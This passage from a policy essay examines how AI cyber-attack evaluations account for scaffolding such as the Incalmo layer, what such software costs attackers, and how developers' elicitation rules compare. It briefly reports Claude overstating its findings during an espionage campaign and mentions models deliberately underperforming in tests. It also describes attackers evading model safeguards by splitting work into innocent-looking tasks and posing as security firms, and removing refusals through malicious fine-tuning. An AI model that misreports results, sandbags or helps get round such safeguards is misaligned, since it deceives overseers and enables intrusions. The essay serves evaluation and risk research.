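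With no deception in place, this script achieved every goal in four of five networks and an average of 66% of the goals in the fifth. The four were modelled on Equifax, Colonial Pipeline, a chain and a star, like several of the networks in the Incalmo research. Incalmo with Sonnet 4 acquired every asset in only 9 of its 40 networks. The two sets of networks are different, and a person had to write the script, so we can't tell from these figures how a script would do on the 40, though zero seems far too low an estimate.

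The table shows what happens to the shares as the assumption changes.

| Networks the layer wins without a model (assumed) | Model's share of 37 | Layer's share of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 32 |
| 37 | 1.5 | 35.5 |

In the last row the interaction is negative (37 − 3 − 37 = −3) because the model and the script are substitutes. Someone could fill in the correct row by running a Perry-style script on the 40 networks. Until someone does, the split of 20 to 17 only illustrates the method.

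### Replacing the model

A simpler approach is to replace one part and see how much the result changes. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) observes that researchers rarely measure how much of an agent's improvement comes from its scaffold and how much from its model. It measures both contributions by varying the scaffold and the model independently on the same tasks.

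Singer and colleagues connected ten models to Incalmo and tested them on ten networks. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-4o mini to leading ones such as Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each succeeded on 6 to 9 networks. When the researchers kept Sonnet 4 but replaced Incalmo with the best shell system, it succeeded on 2. Changing the model therefore changed the result by at most 3 networks, which was less than the effect of removing Incalmo.

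This is consistent with a Shapley share of 20 out of 37 because the two methods use different baselines. The Shapley calculation compares the model with having no model at all, while the replacement test compares it with the alternatives, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing one more model. Even if some language model has to do the planning, a new one may add little to what its predecessors could do in the same role.

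The result depends on which replacements are available. Singer and colleagues also tried open-weight models with Incalmo, but saw meaningful results only with closed ones. All ten models in the comparison came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which can monitor their users and refuse requests. An open-weight model that only equalled the weakest of the ten would have added little for an attacker who could use any of them, but a great deal for one who wanted to avoid those companies.

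The test may also make the models look more alike than they are, because under the generous measure of success, a model that takes one file scores the same as a model that takes them all. Harder networks might reveal differences between the models. A replacement test should therefore use tasks on which the best models don't already score near the maximum.

### What kinds of help should count?

If a verdict mentions help, evaluators need a way to tell fair help from help that spoils the test. They could distinguish generic help from help designed for a particular target. Incalmo provides both. Its task agents are meant to work on any network, and the prompt's description of the target includes little more than the attacker's goal and an address range. But its early exploit library seems to have covered only the flaws in the test networks.

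An experiment on ordinary office work suggests how to measure the difference. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave AI agents simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Some agents received a plan for the specific task, while others received shuffled policy text with the same number of words. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. Because both groups had extra text, Zhang and colleagues could attribute the gain to the plans' content.

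Evaluators could do the same with Incalmo. They could equip one copy with exploits for the flaws in the test networks, and another with an equally large set chosen without looking at the networks. The difference in results would show how much the target-specific exploits helped and how far the result applies to other networks. Target-specific help would still be legitimate, since a real attacker may spend months preparing for one company.

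Another possible line is between public and private tools, but it is a poor test of what a model can do. If a company published its private attack software, the model would stay the same and only the risk would change. The distinction is easy to check, and attackers can get public tools more easily, so it belongs in an estimate of danger, alongside how easily an attacker could build an equivalent.

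A more promising distinction is between help that carries out the model's decisions and help that gives away the answer. In an example Harding and Sharadin discuss, someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks it for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition. Their test is to change something relevant, such as one of the numbers, and see whether the output changes too. The output should also stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as different wording.

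Incalmo's attack graph service needs this kind of check because it can recommend the next step. If a model only copies the recommendations, its success shows little about its ability to plan. A tester could have the service recommend some useless routes and see whether the model notices that they don't work. The existing evidence suggests the models weren't just copying, since they often ignored the service and still succeeded on some networks when they could not query it.

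Whether the software's help is fair depends on the ability being tested. When Incalmo chooses and runs an exploit, it carries out the model's decision about where to go next. That is fair help if the test is whether the model can plan a route through a network, but if the test is whether it can exploit known flaws, Incalmo has done the whole exercise for it. Anthropic's negative verdict on Sonnet 3.5 was about building a working exploit, so successes with Incalmo's ready-made exploits can't refute it, however many there are. The successes on the 37 networks are evidence about planning, though a short script might have done as well.

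## How easily could an attacker build such software?

A model that needs Incalmo to attack a network is dangerous only if attackers can get Incalmo or equivalent software. They could copy the published program, adapt it to networks it wasn't made for, or design their own. Copying it takes very little effort. The effort needed to adapt it or design a replacement is harder to estimate, and has probably fallen a good deal since early 2025.

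### Copying Incalmo

Incalmo is a small program. Singer and colleagues put it at about 8,000 lines of Python, and they reused public tools such as Caldera and Metasploit. The count depends on which code is included. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, counted 4,902 lines in its core and 52,603 in its whole public repository.

The repository, prompts and simulated networks are free to download. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most about $15 in model fees. Runs with Google's Gemini 2 Flash stayed within the free allowance. Singer and colleagues say they built Incalmo partly because human teams that test a company's network by attacking it need specialists, which makes them expensive.

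Apart from the fees, an attacker needs a model that will cooperate. Incalmo gave meaningful results only with closed models, so an attacker in 2025 needed a company's model and had to get past its safeguards. Some attackers have since avoided paying for a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid AI service.

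### Adapting it to a new network

An attacker who copies Incalmo also gets its limits. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Incalmo, had taken all the target data in two of three simulated networks. It did not consider this a sign of immediate harm because the software "does not yet generalize outside of these scenarios". In June 2025 it said, more mildly, that attackers would have to add new tools before Incalmo could threaten real networks.

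These statements are good evidence that adaptation was a real obstacle, since Anthropic had helped create Incalmo. But they predate the November 2025 version, and a network can be unfamiliar in several ways.

An unfamiliar layout seems to be a fairly small problem. A program generated the layouts of 30 of the 40 networks in the November version, and Incalmo obtained a critical asset in at least 27 of those 30.

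Unfamiliar flaws are a bigger problem, because a real company may run hundreds of products that Incalmo's exploit library doesn't cover. Adding an already published exploit may be a small job, and the connection to Metasploit could add many at once. But Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo only on networks they had built, so their results don't show how well it handles flaws they had not planned for. Anthropic's objection is weaker than it was in February 2025, but these experiments don't refute it.

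A model could fill some of the gaps, as Sonnet 3.5 did when it replaced Incalmo's code for moving between machines.

Researchers have also begun to automate adaptation. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a deliberately simple hacking agent. After a failed attempt, a model reads the record, identifies what went wrong and rewrites parts of the scaffold, such as the general strategy, the rules for using the command line and a library of know-how. Several altered versions then try the same target, and the model further alters the most promising ones, up to a total of 16 attempts.

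Fan and colleagues tested this with four open models. On average, the rewritten agent solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks than the original agent did in 16 attempts. The largest gain was on a set of 33 penetration tests (simulated break-ins), where the success rate of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B rose from 24.3% to 63.6%. A human-designed agent for the same tests reached 27.3% with that model, although it had only four attempts.

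*PenForge* (2026) applies a related idea to web applications, creating specialised agents during a test so that nobody has to prepare them by hand. Neither PenForge nor CyberEvolver has been shown to adapt an attack to a network of dozens of machines. CyberEvolver also needs repeated failed attempts against the same target and a clear signal when it succeeds. A company with working alarms might stop the attack before it reached 16 attempts.

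### Designing it from nothing

Incalmo's length is the best available guide to the labour involved in building it, because Singer and colleagues did not publish how many hours it took. Judged by length, building such software has become much easier. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines, more than 60 times as many as Incalmo.

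That comparison makes an attack layer seem easier to build than it would be. Sumner had a working program to copy, so it was clear what each part should do. The builder of a new attack layer has to find a design that works, and the version with 19 small actions failed, which shows how much the design matters. But Singer and colleagues have published their design, so later builders do not have to rediscover it.

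Builders also need somewhere to test their software, and the 40 test networks described by Singer and colleagues are public. The researchers calculated that running each of nine attack systems with each of ten models on all 40 networks would cost up to $270,000 and take 937 days, so they ran only part of that programme. An attacker needs only one system and one model that work together. At the same rates, testing one such pair five times on each network would cost at most $3,000 and take about 250 hours.

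Red-run, an attack framework, is a closer example than Bun. One employee of Black Lantern Security, a company that tests its clients' defences, built it in about two weeks. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A central agent keeps a database of everything the attack has found, chooses the next task and gives it to a specialised agent with written instructions for that kind of work. The database and the division into tasks resemble Incalmo's, but in red-run language models do the technical work that ordinary code does in Incalmo.

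A professional built a prototype in two weeks. It took between 45 minutes and three hours to break into one practice target that its builder had used repeatedly during development. Black Lantern Security reports that the prototype's agents ignore some of their instructions, get stuck on mundane problems and do nothing to conceal their activity. The company advises against using it on live systems and thinks it works better with a skilled person in charge.

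An attacker with a recent model may need even less software. Happe and Cito's Cochise, from TU Wien, is 630 lines of code. One model keeps a list of tasks and passes each to a fresh session, which runs the commands on a Kali Linux machine. Cochise has no library of exploits, so it isn't an abstraction layer in the sense used here. The researchers ran it on a public practice network of five Windows servers, divided into three separately administered domains. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each took over all three domains in three of five runs. Each captured account cost an average of $0.11 with Gemini and $0.74 with Opus.

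Happe and Cito compare that network to one belonging to a badly maintained small business. The network had common weaknesses but no inner networks to cross, so it didn't test the part of an Equifax-style attack that requires going through one machine to reach another.

Short programs can still be hard to get right. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) cites the CHECKMATE system, which raised success by more than 20% and cut costs by more than half through changes to the scaffold alone. It also cites a benchmark on which complete attacks succeeded at most 31% of the time, even where systems did well on the individual stages. An attacker could therefore write a scaffold in two weeks that rarely completes an attack.

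### What a small budget buys

Once attackers have a scaffold, they can pay to improve it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what a small budget can achieve. The researchers gave an open-weight model from 2024 a standard scaffold for hacking puzzles. They then allowed eight hours of computing, costing less than $36 in total, on a high-end AI chip called an H100. They ruled out help from experts or stronger models to isolate what the model could do for itself.

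They compared five uses of the budget:

- making more attempts at each puzzle
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successful solutions
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, meaning the sequence of planning, reasoning and tool use

The original agent solved 58% of the puzzles on average in a single attempt. The best method, revising the prompt, raised the success rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. Some of this gain comes from allowing several attempts instead of one. The test was also small and fairly easy, with 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students.

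Redesigning the workflow is the closest of the five to building a better scaffold. It produced improved versions, even though the same model did both the redesigning and the hacking. But the results varied a lot between versions, and the redesign used up computing time before any attack began. With only eight hours available, extra attempts and better prompts were a better use of the time.

The $36 figure doesn't transfer directly to network attacks. A puzzle can be restarted from the same position after every failure, but on a live network a few wrong passwords may lock an account or alert someone. Wei and colleagues call such an environment "stateful" and list attacks on networks as an example. There, an attacker has to make most of the improvements to the software beforehand, on a copy of the target or on practice networks like those published with Incalmo. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026)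 found that success on Cybench, a set of harder hacking puzzles, climbs steadily with spending on the model, but this result doesn't transfer directly to network attacks either.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers who had built their own framework. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

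A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude then divided the work into small technical tasks, such as scanning or checking a password, and passed them to other sessions of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for real security firms. The framework's own code kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that Claude Code ran on a Kali Linux machine with public attack tools connected to it.

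The framework divided the work differently from Incalmo. Its custom code mostly coordinated the operation, while Claude found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The technical skill came largely from the model and from public tools, and Anthropic describes the group's own programming as "integration rather than novel capabilities". Such a framework is probably easier to imitate than a library of reliable exploits, though Anthropic did not estimate what it cost.

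Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It inferred this from the pattern of activity and from the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second. People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

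The group was well resourced, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Did the campaign contradict the verdict on Sonnet 4.5?

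About two weeks after detecting the campaign, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an assessment that included testers' doubts about whether it could conduct mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations. When the campaign became public, critics argued that this assessment must have been too low. The attackers had presumably used an earlier model, which had done most of the work in a real espionage operation, and Anthropic's own tests indicated that Sonnet 4.5 was better at hacking than its predecessors. The critics expected other assessments to prove too low as well, because people keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release.

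Some replies defended the verdict's wording but didn't find it very reassuring. The attackers mainly used standard tools, which are not especially hard to learn, so they didn't need a model capable of advanced operations. Anthropic may also have known about the campaign when it published the verdict and decided that an attack with human approval at each critical step was not "mostly autonomous". The verdict would then be consistent with the campaign, but it would still have led readers to underestimate what attackers could do with the model.

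The two findings can both be true, as the replies say. Testers judged Sonnet 4.5 with the help they gave it, while the attackers had a purpose-built framework and people supervising it. But the critics are right that, in practice, people could not safely rely on the verdict by assuming that nobody outside a laboratory was likely to build such a framework. That assumption was already wrong when Anthropic published the verdict.

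### Attackers' software in 2026

By 2026 attackers could download a framework instead of building one. Anthropic reports that public packages such as PentAGI provide much of the same scaffolding as the espionage group's software. Several of the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used these packages or programs derived from them.

One Russian-speaking criminal group ran an open-source attack platform against companies' web applications. The group also found a way into one AI company and repeated the method against about 30 others in roughly four days, with small changes for each. This is a real example of an attack becoming easy to adapt, at least to similar targets. The group mainly wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

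Other groups built more of their own software. A Russian espionage group set up agents that checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuilt it until the products no longer could. Incalmo's experiments didn't include this kind of rebuilding. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents search security products around the clock for unknown flaws. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Software like this could eventually let attackers go beyond the known flaws to which Incalmo is restricted.

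Most criminals who use AI don't seem to be running multi-host attacks with it. Guru and colleagues found that 54 of the 832 accounts Anthropic had banned (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a network, while 560 used it to write malicious software. They expect scaffolding to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest. The espionage group used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it had software that joined those techniques into one operation.

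*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill who broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools. The number and variety of the tools would normally have indicated a well-funded team of programmers.

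The tools worked on easy targets. The attacker got into the firewalls through exposed login pages and weak passwords, and took complete databases of users' credentials from some of the networks. Against harder targets, the attacker mostly failed. The tools broke in unusual situations, and the attacker could not fix a failed exploit or improvise when a network differed from the plan. In notes, the attacker recorded that some systems were already patched and described one victim's key machines as "well-protected". In such cases the attacker usually moved on to another target.

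Anthropic goes further, concluding from its cases that intent now separates state groups from criminals more than sophistication does. The AWS case is a reason to doubt this. Anthropic selected the most notable operations it had found, which probably leaves out many failures. AWS could read the attacker's own files, which showed the failures too. But the AWS case is older than many of Anthropic's, and models improved during 2026, so the gap in skill may have narrowed since.

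### Which attackers could afford it?

An attacker's cost per target is roughly *B*/*n* + *a* + *r*, where *B* is the cost of building the software, *n* is the number of targets, *a* is the cost of adapting the software to each target, and *r* is the model fee for each attack.

Suppose an expert takes two weeks to build the software, and that time is worth $10,000. The building cost per target is then $10,000 for one target, about $333 for 30 targets, as in the espionage campaign, and about $17 for 600. The last figure is close to the most that Singer and colleagues paid in model fees for one attack. At that scale, an attacker can almost ignore the cost of building. Adaptation becomes the main expense, and an attacker can avoid most of it by choosing only easy targets, as the firewall attacker did.

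| | State-backed group | Organised criminals | Lone attacker with limited skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Ample | Proceeds of earlier thefts | Little, but may steal access to models |
| Targets in documented cases | About 20 to 50 | About 30 AI companies in one case, 200 customers of one supplier in another | More than 600 devices |
| Can they switch to easier targets? | Often not | Usually | Usually |
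| Likely source of software | Own framework | Own tools or public packages | Public packages or AI-written tools |

State-backed groups can pay to build such software and adapt it to their targets. They often have to, because a group that wants one ministry's files can't substitute another's. A public abstraction layer would save these groups some work, but probably wouldn't give them an ability they couldn't otherwise get.

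Criminal groups gain more from cheap software because it makes smaller victims worth attacking. Anthropic describes one such group that broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of the supplier's customers, which spread the effort of the first break-in across many victims.

Public software would make the largest difference to an attacker who has little skill and a particular victim in mind, because that person can't build a framework, easily adapt one, or move on to an easier target. The firewall attacker's record suggests that a well-maintained network would still stop many such attackers. But the political hacker with the stolen API keys, working alone against a definite set of targets in European politics and media, got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations. This hacker used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and to build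 tools as the attacks required them.

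## How much help do testing rules say a model should get?

Attackers in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a state-backed group with its own framework to people who downloaded ready-made packages. Testers have to decide which of these attackers to imitate. Testers who imitate the state-backed group will build new software for the model, while those who imitate a novice will probably use only software that a novice could download.

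Some AI developers have written their own rules about this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI and Nvidia are not on that list, though their policies describe safeguards for released models. The European Union also has a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with its AI Act.

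### Whose resources must testers match?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testers to approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the AI model. (A threat model describes who might attack, how, and with what resources.) Testers are supposed to use the AI model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the model's parameters, testers should also consider what an attacker could achieve by training it further.

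This framework is from April 2025, but OpenAI was still using it in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model in the highest cyber category. Two weeks earlier, the company had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

The two parts of OpenAI's standard can conflict. If the threat model describes a novice, that person may be unable to operate the best existing scaffold. The same scaffold may be too weak if the threat model describes a state-backed group, because the group can build a better one.

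Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a similar standard, which has since lapsed. Anthropic's researchers could show that a model was safely below a capability threshold only if they tried to get dangerous results from it, with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", and failed. They had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals, so they tested versions without those safeguards. They also had to consider any scaffolding, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

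Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains this standard. The July 2026 version commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case that its models are risky, and to publishing the evidence in regular risk reports. It doesn't specify how much help a model should get in the tests. Anthropic explains that it can't yet say in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It describes how it assesses cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, published to meet a legal requirement.

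Under its framework as of February 2025, Google DeepMind aimed to give a model appropriate scaffolding, so that its tests would also cover the systems others were likely to build with the model. Under draft guidance on misuse from NIST, the American standards agency, developers start from the attackers instead, drawing up profiles of likely threats before they test.

The EU's Code, published in July 2025, requires developers to match what malicious users could realistically get out of a model, using elicitation that is at least state of the art. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, quotes the definition of "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

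A "realistic attacker" standard gives testers little guidance until someone specifies the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, recommends that developers state which tools, skills and resources an attack would need, and how capable the attackers are. It also notes that companies' thresholds mostly concern people with little skill, and that the frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use the models. Those groups could do the most harm and are also the most likely to build an abstraction layer. A developer who considers only novices can therefore test without expert-built software and still technically comply with a realistic-attacker rule.

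| Rule | Whose resources must testers match? | Are scaffolds named? | Is there a safety margin? | Is an abstraction layer required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | The attacker in its threat model | Yes, the best available | Not in this document | Arguably, if one is already available |
| Anthropic, 2025 (superseded) | Realistic attackers | Yes | Informal forecasts | Allowed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not specified | No | Not specified | Left open |
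| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | People likely to build systems with the model | Yes | Early alert thresholds | Left open |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Realistic malicious users | Yes | Yes, of unspecified size | Probably, if attackers could get one |

### Would testers have to use Incalmo?

None of these rules mentions abstraction layers, so the last column is a matter of interpretation. OpenAI's wording comes closest to requiring one. Incalmo is free to download and far outperformed a shell, so a tester looking for the best available scaffold for a multi-host attack would have had to try it or something at least as good. But OpenAI's phrase "presently-available" doesn't require anyone to build a layer that doesn't exist yet. If Singer and colleagues had kept their code private, OpenAI could have complied with its framework by testing the same models with a shell.

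Anthropic's 2025 policy also depended on what other people had published. Anthropic wanted its conclusions to hold unless there were "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning better ways to use a finished model. A footnote defined "widely accessible" as within reach of a moderately resourced group, without "large amounts of custom infrastructure" or confidential information. Incalmo falls within that definition because it was published, and might have fallen outside it otherwise. Any layer that one professional could now write in a few weeks with a coding agent probably falls within it too. The policy therefore came to cover more software without a change in its wording.

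That policy had a bigger gap in how it applied to hacking. The elicitation standard was part of the assessment that checked models against formal capability thresholds, which concerned weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed further investigation. It promised specialised tests for these abilities, before or after release, but set no standard for elicitation. Anthropic therefore did more than its policy strictly required when it tested models with Incalmo.

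The order in which a company runs its tests can also matter more than the wording of its standard. OpenAI starts with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that it can repeat for every model. If the results stay below a preset level, its safety advisers may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. More expensive work, such as attacks by human experts, is for cases where the advisers want more evidence. OpenAI intends the automated tests to use good scaffolds, but if they used only a shell, the advisers could clear a model like Sonnet 4 before anyone tried it with better software.

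Testers' methodological guides don't resolve this either. METR's distinction between spurious and real bottlenecks is hard to apply to 8,000 lines of code, though it is easy to apply to a badly worded prompt. The AI Security Institute's guide includes agent scaffolds among the techniques worth testing, but it is a guide to running experiments, so it leaves open how much software a tester must build before giving up.

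### Allowing for later improvements

Even a thorough test can use only the methods available at the time, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get from the model. It also promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its tests as needed.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from a newsletter that follows companies' safety practices, argues that this is not enough. Every test gives a lower bound, but "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A company judges a model safe to release because it believes attackers can get only so much out of it. To support that belief, the company would have to add a safety buffer to its test results, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. The framework has no such buffer.

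This criticism seems right about the 2025 framework. OpenAI mentions there that if a model deliberately does badly in tests, one possible response is to use a conservative upper bound on its honest results. It doesn't extend the idea to a model that does badly because its software is poor.

OpenAI has since partly met the objection. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian rules, OpenAI says it allows "appropriate safety margins". For example, it says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is a real margin, though OpenAI doesn't say how large it is. The framework also states that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability. This fits awkwardly with the lower-bound principle, because a low score can rule out a capability only if better software would not have raised the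 score much.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, included using 1% of computing power for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between the tested model and the danger level. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer.

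Anthropic's record supports the second reason. In reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of past versions that one set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some other tests did not use basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. But research cited by the AI Security Institute estimated that elicitation improves a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so better elicitation alone could have used up a sixfold buffer.

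Anthropic's 2025 policy replaced the earlier approach with forecasts and repeated testing. The company informally estimated how much widely available techniques would improve before the next full assessment. It also treated six months of new elicitation methods as a reason to test a model again. It used elapsed time because it had no way to measure the improvements themselves.

A margin estimated from ordinary progress probably would not have anticipated Incalmo. The small budget in Wei and colleagues' experiment raised a hacking agent's success rate by about 23 percentage points. A tester who added the same 23 points to Sonnet 4's result with a shell would have predicted success on about 12 of the 40 networks, but Incalmo succeeded on 37. The tasks were different, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a margin works for gradual improvements and fails when someone finds a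 much better way to divide up the work. Testers can reliably find out about that kind of improvement only by trying to make it.

### Reporting the best of several scaffolds

Some testers already try more than one scaffold. Irregular, a company that specialises in security tests of AI models, reports its results for an OpenAI model in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. For FrontierCyber, its newest set of tests, it gives "best-harness success rates", the rate for whichever scaffold did best.

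FrontierCyber has 197 challenges on real, current software and hardware with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants flaws in the targets or tells the model where to look. Each run starts from the same configuration and has a fixed goal that the testers can verify. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty beforehand and corrects the estimate after seeing how models did.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197, or about 10%. In each success, the model broke into a product people were using at the time. One of the flaws it found was in a popular database server, and Irregular estimates that finding and exploiting it would typically take an experienced person several days.

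Irregular ran two other sets of tests. One has 11 long scenarios in which the model must carry out an entire attack, which makes it the closest of the three sets to a multi-host test. The model solved 7 of the 11 at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. The other set has 22 shorter tasks of medium or high difficulty, and the model solved all of them at least once. It averaged 98% on those that simulate attacks on networks and 56% on those that require it to avoid detection. Irregular concludes that the model is still unreliable at completing many kinds of operation from start to finish. Irregular uses the best-harness label only for FrontierCyber, so the label doesn't show how much a better scaffold would have helped with the long scenarios.

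Taking the best result from several scaffolds makes a tester less likely to underestimate a model because of one bad scaffold. It is also the natural way to follow OpenAI's rule, since a tester can't know which scaffold is best without comparing some. But if all the scaffolds compared are versions of a shell, the result won't show how the model would perform with an abstraction layer. Irregular doesn't describe the scaffolds it compared, so it's hard to tell whether any resembled an abstraction layer.

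Reporting the best scaffold's score also tends to overstate the success rate, because that scaffold may have won partly by luck. Suppose three equally good scaffolds each have a 10% chance of solving any of 197 challenges, with one attempt per challenge. If their results are independent, the best of the three will score nearly 12% on average, which is a small error. With 11 scenarios and a true success rate of 28%, the best score would be about 11 percentage points too high on average. A tester can avoid this by using half of the tasks to choose the scaffold and reporting its score on the other half.

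A best-harness rate can also understate what an attacker could do. Suppose one scaffold solves 12 challenges and another solves 8 different ones. The tester reports 12, but an attacker with both scaffolds can solve 20. The combined number is more relevant for estimating risk, at least if the attacker can tolerate some failed attempts.

### Training a model to be dangerous before releasing it

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, attackers can change the model as well as the software around it. They can train it to stop refusing and then to be better at hacking. AI Lab Watch considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can withdraw a model once people clearly misuse it. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it.

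Before 2025, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had trained for particular kinds of misuse. According to AI Lab Watch, it ignored this promise. But OpenAI did run such a test on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and described the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to comply with dangerous requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model could write and run code as it practised on capture-the-flag puzzles, where a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text.

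The resulting model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for cybersecurity, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too, even after hostile training. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This test was very demanding in one way, because OpenAI has better training methods than almost any attacker. If its researchers couldn't make the model dangerous by training it, few others could have at the time. But the study's "worst case" mainly covered training. Wei and colleagues gained more from revising prompts than from training, and Sonnet 4's results on the 40 networks improved greatly with no training at all. A model trained on puzzles may still fail on a network of 50 machines when it works through a shell, but succeed when it works through an abstraction layer. To cover that possibility,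 a developer would also have to give the specially trained model the best attack software and test it on networks as well as puzzles.

The comparison with o3 has the same limitation. If testers had judged o3 only with weak scaffolds, its rating would have been too low, and so would any rating that used it as a reference point.

### Can anyone compare the results?

If each tester can add whatever help seems useful, a score partly measures the tester's skill. Fan and colleagues, for example, more than doubled one model's success rate on penetration tests by automatically rewriting its agent. If one laboratory published the figure from before the rewrite and another published the figure from after it, a reader might think they had tested different models.

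This is a serious problem when judging whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On the shorter tasks, the two were within about two percentage points in all three categories. A modest improvement to the scaffold between the two tests could have made a larger difference than the change of model.

Using one simple scaffold for every model makes the procedure easy to repeat, but it understates the risk, as the 37 failures with a shell show. It also may not allow a fair comparison. If a task is too hard for any model with a shell, they all score close to zero, and evaluators can't tell which of them would become dangerous with better software. A generous scaffold can cause the opposite problem, as when ten models of very different strength got similar results with Incalmo. A fixed scaffold can also suit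 some models better than others, as the reversal between a small and a large model in *More Is Not Always Better* suggests.

A tester who wants to compare models can run them all with the same scaffold, ideally on tasks where scores are not close to zero or the maximum. A tester who wants to estimate what attackers could do should try to find the best scaffold for each model, and publish those results alongside the same-scaffold results. The best-scaffold results will still depend on the tester's skill, but the harm a real attacker can do also depends on the attacker's skill.

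Readers could interpret that figure much better if testers also reported the effort behind it, such as the number of scaffolds they tried, the computing power and the expert hours. Anthropic's old 1% rule would have standardised only the computing power. A laboratory could have used that 1% on repeated attempts with a shell and never found what Singer and colleagues found by redesigning the software.

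## How have developers judged models that succeed only with help?

Developers publish their judgments in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how they tested it. In three successive system cards in 2025, Anthropic reported tests on simulated networks from the Incalmo research, and it handled the extra software differently each time. OpenAI tested a model on its own networks the same year and deliberately varied how much help the model got.

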